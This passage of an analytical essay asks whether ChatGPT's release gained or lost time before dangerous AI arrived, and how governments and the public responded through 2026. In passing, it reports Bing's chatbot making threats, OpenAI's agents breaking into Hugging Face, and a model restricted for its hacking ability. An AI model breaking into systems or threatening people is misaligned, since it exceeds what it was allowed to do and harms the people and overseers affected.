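|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's new Bing, 7 February 2023 | 10 | +9 | +6 | +2 | −6 | −16 |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 15 | +14 | +11 | +7 | −1 | −11 |
| A Google chatbot, six months later | 26 | +25 | +22 | +18 | +10 | 0 |
| Nothing for a year | 52 | +51 | +48 | +44 | +36 | +26 |

Bing is a plausible candidate because Microsoft had been working on its chatbot since the summer of 2022, although without ChatGPT's example it might have launched later or more carefully. The six-month estimate for Google is a LessWrong commenter's guess. The scenario in the last row would require OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all to hold back, which seems unlikely given what OpenAI and Microsoft were preparing.

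The table treats *a* and *b* as independent, but they are linked. If GPT-4 had set off the same race 15 weeks later, with the same companies and the same money, everything that followed would have come at most 15 weeks later, and *b* could not be larger than *a*. It would probably be much smaller, because the laboratories would have kept working in the meantime. Suppose that computing power for the leading models would have grown threefold a year until the public woke up and fourfold a year afterwards. Waiting 15 weeks would then have delayed later AI by only about three weeks, since

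*b* = *a* × (1 − ln 3 / ln 4) ≈ 0.21*a*.

So ChatGPT's release lost more time than it gained only if it started a larger or more reckless race than GPT-4 would have. That is possible, since Google's managers might have panicked less over a product they had seen coming. But under the plan OpenAI was considering, the public would have first seen a chat assistant and a stronger model on the same day, which might have caused even more excitement. Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks depends on ChatGPT having made the race worse as well as earlier, and there is little evidence either way.

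The sum also counts only the time after the public has noticed AI. Christiano defended this in a footnote he added later, writing that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm because people were doing so little in a typical week of 2018 to reduce the risks from AI. But some researchers were already studying GPT-3 and its successors through OpenAI's API. They did not need the warning, so for them *a* was close to zero, and they lost *b* weeks because of the release.

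### Estimates of months or years

Some people thought the race had brought powerful AI forward by much more than a few weeks. In 2023, one forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought it three to five months closer, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. Reuters later reported that the rumour had hurried OpenAI in November 2022, which supports the part about ChatGPT. But its report doesn't suggest that OpenAI brought GPT-4 forward, and Roose's sources said the company had already planned to release it in early 2023.

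The post's author replied that it was "a big leap" to conclude that releasing a product some months earlier brings transformative AI forward by as many months. Research would have continued while OpenAI held ChatGPT back, and the established laboratories already had enough money to work at close to full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would then have been just as impressive and profitable. Releasing ChatGPT a few months later would have made little difference if investment depends mainly on how capable the best visible AI is, but more if it depends on how long investors have been excited. The author expected the truth to lie somewhere in between, and noted that policymakers would also have started paying attention later.

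The commenter answered that the number of months is only a lower bound, because an early release also brings forward investment, demand for chips and the arrival of talented people, and these effects compound. That would be true if each sped up the others without limit. But all three would have come eventually, and moving them forward by three months does not obviously move the result forward by more than three.

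A still larger estimate came from a participant in a discussion of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, who guessed that without OpenAI the world would have taken three to seven years longer to develop something like ChatGPT. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argued that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk of human extinction, mainly because its products were useful enough, and made enough mistakes, to make an abstract debate concrete. The three-to-seven-year estimate includes the effect of OpenAI's decisions to build much larger models and to invest in RLHF. OpenAI had made both decisions long before November 2022, so keeping ChatGPT private would not have undone them.

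The same participant described two extreme cases that help explain why people disagree so much about *b*. If AI arrives whenever computing power becomes cheap enough, nothing OpenAI releases can change the date, and an early chatbot only gives people more warning. If progress depends on ideas, a famous product brings the date forward by showing everyone which idea works. The truth is presumably a mixture, which the participant thought was closer to the second case. But OpenAI had already published the main idea behind ChatGPT in its papers on GPT-3 and RLHF. The release added proof that the public wanted such a product, which matters more to investors than to researchers.

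Someone else replied that years of research before language models would have been mostly wasted, because nobody knew what kind of AI they were preparing for. On this view, time becomes useful once researchers have something realistic to study. This is a fairly persuasive argument for building language models, but a much weaker one for releasing ChatGPT, since researchers already had the models.

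In *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, the public first meets language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025, when companies have already begun to use them for office work. That would make *a* very large, about 120 weeks. But the story also assumes that nobody had worried about AGI beforehand, so it describes a different history of the whole field rather than a different launch date.

### What later investment means for the guesses

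The guess of $10 billion looks reasonable for 2023, when investment in generative AI rose by about $22 billion. For the guess to be right, ChatGPT would have had to cause nearly half of that increase. The guess is probably far too low for the years since. If ChatGPT caused 6% of the investment in generative AI in 2025, that would add another $10 billion. Christiano had doubted that ChatGPT's reception raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion. In November 2026, the stock market valued Anthropic, which had let OpenAI go first, at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

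But Christiano's error about the dollars does not mean he was equally wrong about the weeks, because *b* depends on how much larger investment was than it would have been without the release. On the earlier assumption of fourfold growth, bringing AI forward by four weeks takes 11% more computing power, and 15 weeks takes 49% more. ChatGPT could have had the larger effect only if investors would not have put in the same money after GPT-4 anyway. Those who spent hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 had seen much better models than the one OpenAI released in November 2022, and many of them would probably have made the same decision if they had first heard of chatbots in March 2023.

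Training compute kept growing at about the same rate after ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against a very large *b*, but growth might have slowed if no chatbot had become popular. If it had slowed from fourfold to threefold a year and stayed there, *b* would have passed 15 weeks after about a year and five months. This is the strongest argument that the release lost time, but it holds only if GPT-4 would have been a commercial disappointment without that release.

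### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI consulted forecasters it had chosen for their results in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI. It asked them how concrete indicators of acceleration risk would change if it altered aspects of the launch such as the timing, the publicity and the way it made money from the model.

They expected both a further six-month delay and a quieter launch than GPT-3's to reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not publish the indicators or the size of the predicted effects, so the forecasts show only the direction of *b*. The company called the method "still experimental". In a separate analysis, it listed factors that can speed up AI development between countries, including government innovation policies, informal alliances, export control agreements and know-how that scientists share.

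The prediction about delay bears on *a* − *b*. By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, ChatGPT had already alerted the public, so waiting until September would have reduced acceleration while giving up little warning. The main drawback would have been that people went on judging AI by a weaker model, and even that would have been partly avoidable, because Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in Bing. The argument that an early release gains time was therefore much weaker for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT.

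ChatGPT is a good test of the prediction about publicity, since it started a race despite its quiet launch. A company can't control how much attention a product gets, so to limit acceleration it has to decide when to release the product.

### Why shorter forecasts do not prove acceleration

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in early 2023 that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years left before AI becomes dangerous. He illustrated this with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The year before, its users had expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in about 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control it.

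If ChatGPT and its competitors had brought superintelligence forward by twelve years, *b* would be more than 600 weeks, about forty times Habryka's highest original estimate. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. More basically, a forecast can change either because the world has changed or because the forecaster has learned something. Suppose that superintelligence was always going to arrive in 2031, and that people expected it in 2043 only because they had never used a language model. ChatGPT would then have cut their forecast by twelve years without changing the actual date. In that case, the shorter forecast is the warning that early release is supposed to provide, and it should be counted in *a*.

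In another Metaculus question, forecasters predict when a single system will pass a set of tests, such as solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then, about a year later, to January 2026. The number of forecasters meanwhile grew from about 20 to 747, so part of the change may reflect who was answering. One forum commenter saw the steepest drop in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, but another thought the data were too noisy to date the drop that precisely.

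Forecasts have also moved later. In February 2026, Metaculus's users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, two years later than their forecast a year earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. This shift suggests that forecasts are a poor measure of the pace of AI, because it would imply that progress slowed sharply in 2025, when private investment more than doubled.

The longer forecasts now seem to have been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Forecasters who correct this error will expect AI sooner even if progress hasn't sped up.

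Some forecasts do respond to real acceleration. METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Unlike the Metaculus figures from 2023, this shift rests partly on a measured change in speed. But the acceleration comes from AI models that can do research, so ChatGPT's release contributed to it only to the extent that it helped those models arrive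 sooner.

### Whether speed now can buy time later

So far, *b* has counted only against the release. OpenAI's defenders make several arguments that moving quickly at first can leave more time at the end, when AI is most dangerous. Alexander set out three of them, though he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning and had not asked the company.

He first pointed out that OpenAI's stated case for gradual change did not support going at full speed. A developer who wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4.

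The three arguments assume that a week shortly before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than a week now, which is plausible because researchers can then study systems like the ones they are worried about. But this also makes any week the race removes from that later period a greater loss. If a late week is worth *k* early weeks, the release breaks even when *a* = *kb*. With *a* at 15 and *k* at 4, the release is a net gain only if *b* is below 3.75 weeks, so even Christiano's highest estimate would turn the gain into a slight loss. The defenders' case therefore requires early speed to lengthen the later period, not merely leave its length unchanged.

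### Reducing the overhang

Christiano made the overhang argument about RLHF, but it applies equally to ChatGPT. If developers avoid making AI useful, people underestimate it for longer. Progress is slower at first, then more abrupt when everyone realises the mistake and spends heavily at once. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because developers would have less room to scale up suddenly.

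Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between revealing an ability that AI already has and discovering a new one. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning. For a few years, this trick was known mainly to a small group of people around *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's models. Once it became widely known, laboratories began training models to reason this way. Conjecture thought the years of obscurity had usefully slowed progress.

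Later events support Conjecture on this point, since much of the ability of models such as OpenAI's o3 comes from training on long chains of reasoning. But Christiano was right about spending. Companies can no longer suddenly spend ten times as much, as they could have in 2022, because ten times what the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026 would be roughly a fifth of the American economy.

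The overhang in public understanding has proved harder to remove. Todd found that the public was still underestimating AI after more than two years of chatbots. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch* argues that a disappointing launch can make this worse by giving policymakers a false sense of security, because they judge progress by a product whose improvements are obvious mainly to people who use it for scientific or technical work. The author still favoured continuing iterative deployment for the time being. People learned from ChatGPT that AI had improved, but they had to keep paying attention to notice how fast it was still improving.

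### Building a lead to spend later

In Alexander's version of this argument, careful developers are, for example, two years ahead of careless ones, so they can afford to slow down by two years in total. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years with weak models, while waiting until just before AI becomes dangerous would give them two more years with the models that matter. So the careful developers should go as fast as they can for now.

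Alexander replied that nobody had managed to keep such a lead. DeepMind once thought it had one, until OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched OpenAI's image generator. He concluded that the leaders had only advanced the whole field. He also doubted that a company with a lead would use it to work on safety rather than on profitable products.

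Alexander has been mostly right. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted about a year. Its training pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes give up a little time for safety, which he had doubted. But the pauses were far shorter than the two years in the argument, and OpenAI paused after losing the lead that its early speed was supposed to protect.

### Letting computing power set the pace

Another argument is that working hard on AI now would lengthen the dangerous interval between AI slightly more intelligent than people and AI vastly more intelligent. If researchers found all the easy improvements to their methods now, later progress would depend on building larger computers, which takes years and is hard to hide. Otherwise, a fairly intelligent AI could find those improvements itself and become far more intelligent without anyone noticing.

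One commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* thought that if an equivalent of ChatGPT had been released years later, when computing power was cheaper, the world would have had less time between becoming concerned about AI and facing AGI. Another replied that the release had also attracted a vast amount of money, most of which went into making AI more capable. The first commenter asked whether the public concern was possible without the hype, and thought it better for both to come early, while there was still time to respond.

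Large computers have indeed turned out to be easy to see. Epoch AI can follow the construction of data centres from outside, and a developer could not secretly build one with 100,000 advanced chips. But the easy improvements have evidently not run out. If METR's estimate is right, AI is already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, at the stage when, according to the argument, limits on computing power should be slowing progress. The investment that followed ChatGPT also means that AI systems able to do research will have a huge stock of chips to run on once they exist. ChatGPT's success may therefore have weakened the limit on progress that this argument relies on.

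### Getting a scare early

Alexander's last argument was that moving fast early could leave more time to respond after a "fire alarm", an AI incident that frightened everyone. People had laughed off Bing's threats because nobody got hurt, but he expected such an incident sooner or later. Governments might then act together, companies might agree to stop racing, and more talented people might start working on safety. It would be much better for this to happen five years before AI became truly dangerous than five months before. Moving fast early would lengthen that interval if it brought the incident forward by more than it brought forward the danger.

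This is the same *a* − *b* calculation, with a frightening accident in place of a popular chatbot. Alexander objected that too many things had to go right, since governments could ignore the accident or make things worse. People discussing Critch's post also asked whether, by the same logic, Microsoft deserved even more praise than OpenAI, since Bing had behaved worse. The reply was that a company that tries hard to make its chatbot safe and fails is more alarming than one that has obviously rushed.

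Neither ChatGPT nor Bing did much to alarm people into acting on AI's risks. Many people signed the pause letter of March 2023, but no pause followed. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closest to prompting action. Daily Sabah's *How only 10 days shook the course of AI* (2026), a Reuters report, places the turning point in September, when the leaders of competing companies began to call for a slowdown.

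If Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, the break-in came five to seventeen months earlier, much closer to Alexander's five months than to his five years. Hashim and colleagues reported in November that some people in AI safety had given up on a political solution because AI might be able to train its own successors by the following summer. They thought it was too early to give up, and noted that California had just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories.

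## What governments and the public did with the time

ChatGPT's release gave governments an early warning, and they acted on it at different speeds. China had binding rules for chatbots in force within nine months of the release, while the European Union took 32 months to apply its rules for the models behind them. The United States issued an executive order after 11 months, but a new president revoked it less than 15 months later.

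### China's second attempt

China finished a regulation on AI-generated content on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) explains that officials wrote it mainly to address deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video). It also covered text, but it relied on labels, which do little about a chatbot's false answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which controls online content, decided the regulation was not enough and published a draft of a new one on 11 April 2023.

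Sheehan traces the draft to ChatGPT and the public interest that followed. The draft required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. Chinese companies, scholars and officials then debated how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry.

China's final measures of 10 July were looser than the draft. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), they called for companies to take effective steps to improve their data, dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and exempted systems not offered to the public. The measures took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public sixteen days later.

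China took three months to turn its draft rules on generative AI into final ones, which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called unusually quick. China's existing registry of algorithms helped, because regulators could add chatbots to it. Sheehan describes Chinese regulators issuing a narrow regulation, finding its gaps and issuing another, which is rather like the iterative deployment of AI models.

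China's rules mainly covered what chatbots might tell people, and the government wanted their answers to "embody Core Socialist Values". The rules did much less about dangerous abilities. China also announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a comprehensive AI law. In November 2026, its economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

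### The EU's late chapter on general-purpose models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment. A model with many uses fits badly into such a scheme, and lawmakers were unsure whether to include chatbots. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded," said Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the act, in Macau Daily Times' *Brussels effect*.

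Members of the European Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. On 6 December, the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to extend some requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and left the details for later. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too recently for the agreement to be a response to it.

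In March 2023, Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei proposed treating any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. On 14 June, Parliament adopted a milder position that would require developers of foundation models, which others can adapt to many uses, to identify foreseeable risks. If their models generated content, developers would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in the training data. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes Parliament's version as the first draft to take full account of the new systems.

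Negotiators reached a deal that December after 36 hours of talks. The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and follow copyright law. Developers of the most capable models, generally presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce risks. GPT-4, trained with about twice that, would qualify. These rules applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

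The best evidence that it was useful for ChatGPT to come out before GPT-4 is from Europe. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's committees expected to vote by the end of March 2023 and the full Parliament in mid-April. If the first warning had been GPT-4's release on 14 March, members would have had about two weeks to rethink their position before the committee vote. They could have postponed the vote, as they did anyway, but they would have been much further behind in their work.

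### The White House and Bletchley Park

In early April 2023, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song while President Biden watched. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that interest in ChatGPT had moved AI "from the margins to a central priority" at the White House. The administration had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the previous October, but some advisers had worried that it was giving AI too little attention. Now senior officials met two or three times a week. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said they had to "measure time in weeks".

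Biden signed an executive order on 30 October. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, attributes the order directly to ChatGPT having "stunned the world". AIP's *AI Executive Order Sets Foundation for Regulation, Research, and STEM Visa Reforms* says the order required developers of powerful models that pose serious security risks to keep the government informed of their work. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. Fortune (2023) reported that agencies had between 90 and 365 days to carry out their tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security.

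Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed the order. The British government had set up a £100 million taskforce on foundation models in April, citing ChatGPT and Bard as examples, and announced the summit in June. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised cooperation. The more lasting result was a pair of AI safety institutes, one British and one American, whose staff could test models for dangerous abilities.

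### Months of delay, generations of models

This table gives times in months since ChatGPT's release. The last column shows how much the computing power used for the leading training runs would have grown by the time each measure took effect, assuming fourfold growth a year.

| Response | First proposed | Adopted | Took effect | OpenAI's main new models by then | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
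| China's generative AI measures | 4 | 7 | 8 | GPT-4 | 2.7-fold |
| Bletchley summit and British institute | 6 | 11 | 11, not binding | GPT-4 | 3.6-fold |
| US executive order | 7 or earlier | 11 | 14, when the first reports were due | GPT-4 | 5-fold |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 3 | 18 | 32 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 40-fold |

Each government proposed something within about seven months of ChatGPT's release, so the warning reached officials quickly. They differed mostly in what came next. The EU had to negotiate among its institutions and then gave companies over a year to prepare. By the time its rules applied, developers had moved on to reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which hardly existed when Parliament voted. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

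A general rule can still suit a model that nobody foresaw. The EU's risk-assessment duties apply to reasoning models as well as older ones, and companies could start preparing before the deadline. The slow process therefore produced rules that were harder to undo than Biden's order, which a president could cancel with a signature.

### Beating China as an argument against rules

American fears of losing an AI race to China are older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, dates them to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

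The fear of falling behind China can also justify regulation. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. After the release, key officials became more worried that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that they should slow China down, and they saw no conflict between that and their order on AI safety.

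In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated reason was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later, he signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

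Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The Republican Party had promised the repeal the previous summer, so R1 cannot have prompted the decision, but it did provide a much better justification for it.

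The repeal came just as training runs were reaching the order's threshold. xAI's Grok 4, trained with about five times the threshold number of operations, came out in July 2025, six months after the reporting requirement ended. Biden's officials had used the early warning to prepare for stronger models, but their successors dropped those preparations as the models arrived.

In February 2025, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that month to remove a proposed ban on enforcing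 state AI laws from a budget bill.

### Keeping up with America as an argument in Brussels

Europeans usually worried about competition from the United States. In June 2023, 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's rules would create a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped initiate the letter. By November, France, Germany and Italy were resisting any binding regulation of foundation models.

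Mistral did not exist when the Commission proposed the act or when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The race produced a French company that hoped to compete with OpenAI, which gave France a reason to oppose rules it might otherwise have supported.

American companies lobbied as well. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, counted 277 meetings about AI that members of Parliament had registered in 2023 by mid-October. Industry took part in 185 of them, and the busiest month was March, when Parliament was considering the strictest proposal. Altman said OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply, then took it back. Microsoft argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology, as OpenAI had done shortly before it launched ChatGPT. That would have shifted most of the compliance work to other companies.

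Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings before the final deal, when it feared that negotiators would severely weaken or scrap the rules on foundation models. The final rules were weaker than the March proposal, but they survived opposition from the EU's three largest economies.

The EU later delayed other parts of the act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", an amendment that became law in summer 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the change as a step towards a "more competitive European Union" and cites Mario Draghi's report on Europe's competitiveness.

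Another reason was that the technical standards companies could follow to show compliance were late. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Without the standards, the rules would have been hard to enforce whatever America was doing.

Most of the postponed rules date from the 2021 proposal. The chapter on general-purpose models, which ChatGPT influenced most, was not delayed. The amendment also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Critics disliked the broader shift for opposite reasons. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) warned that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight and Europe's credibility in setting standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argued that the act demands too much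 of high-risk systems and that Brussels had mostly given itself more time without fixing it.

### The case for putting the race first

In 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, set out the American argument in *The Generative AI Moment*. The paper starts from the claim that AI will increase both economic growth and military strength, so a country that falls behind loses some of its ability to defend itself and its values. America's lead came from moving first and could disappear. China built its own version of the internet and the Communist Party kept its control, which many Westerners had expected the internet to loosen. China also went on to excel at drones and batteries.

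SCSP concluded that AI changes "far too quickly" for traditional lawmaking. It still wanted safeguards, but nimble ones that would not let competitors get ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen went further, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". If he is right, a safety rule that makes the United States lose its lead also makes the world more dangerous, even if it prevents some accidents.

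The argument is strongest against rules that would delay American models by months while leaving Chinese ones alone. Biden's order mostly asked companies to report on their work, which would hardly have slowed them. China had also made binding rules for public chatbots before the United States made any, which partly answers Sacks's question about whether China would do the same. DeepSeek developed R1 under those rules. But the rules exempted research that companies kept to themselves, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a government restricted the training of new models.

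Transformer disputes that China is racing towards AGI, noting that the country's main AI strategy focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported groups that influenced Biden's chip controls, which the article criticises.) But China's priorities may be changing. In November 2026, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

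OpenAI's position on regulation is in tension with its case for releasing AI early. In 2023, it argued that gradual releases would give governments time to write regulation. In its recommendations of November 2025, it wrote that AI at about its 2025 level should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork". It added that if superintelligence came very quickly, typical regulation probably couldn't do much. OpenAI did want shared safety standards, public measurement of AI's effects and, if superintelligence came quickly, close work with governments. But under these recommendations, ordinary lawmakers should be making new law during only a rather small part of the time that gradual releases were meant to give them.

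### Washington's return to controls in 2026

Within about a month of Anthropic restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, three more companies, Microsoft, Google and xAI, agreed to let the US government examine their unreleased models for risks to cybersecurity and national security. CNN reported the agreements on 5 May 2026, according to CSET's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026).

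In June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

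The Trump administration, which had revoked a reporting requirement, later stopped a company from offering its models. The models' hacking ability appears to have been the immediate cause, judging by the timing and by what the May agreements cover. Chatbots had been public for three and a half years by then, but Trump's officials had not previously thought they needed such powers. Trump's order came about two months after Mythos, a much faster response than Biden's order, which came 11 months after ChatGPT.

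The earlier response still made the later one easier, because governments would have found it difficult to build their testing capacity in a month. The American safety institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, so by 2026 the government had staff who knew how to test models, and the companies were used to giving them access. Britain's institute had built simulated computer networks to measure models' hacking ability, and reported that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to break through the smaller one.

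Congress had passed no general statute on frontier AI, which is partly why officials fell back on export controls. The government's AI testing process is also hard to scrutinise. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose how the process worked.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

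When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The two governments had at least stopped treating competition as a reason not to talk. (The AI companies' own calls for a slowdown probably helped.)

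### What the public learned

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table covers that question and two others from Pew's surveys, including *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025).

| Share of US adults who | Late 2021 | December 2022 | Summer 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
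|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel more concerned than excited about AI | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | – | 26% | 33% | – | 47% |
| Have ever used ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% |

Americans' concern about AI barely changed in the year before ChatGPT, then rose by 14 percentage points in about eight months. Pew's December 2022 survey works as a baseline because it took place about two weeks after the release, when few people had tried the chatbot. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the jump, though by the summer Americans had also heard about the pause letter and about scientists comparing AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war.

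OpenAI had hoped people would learn firsthand what AI does well and badly. But in the summer of 2023, only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. At least 65% of the concerned adults had therefore never tried ChatGPT, and they must have learned about AI mostly from other people and the news. In a Pew quiz that August, only about a third of adults could say how a chatbot like ChatGPT comes up with its answers.

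After 2023, use nearly doubled and the models improved enormously, but public concern stayed level. People may have become more worried about some dangers and less about others, which a single survey question cannot show. Still, the public seems to have noticed that AI had become powerful, and then not to have changed its view much as AI improved further.

Most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll in October 2026. In the same poll, 21% of Americans said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue in that November's elections. Todd's comparison of forecasts suggests that most Americans still expected too little of AI.
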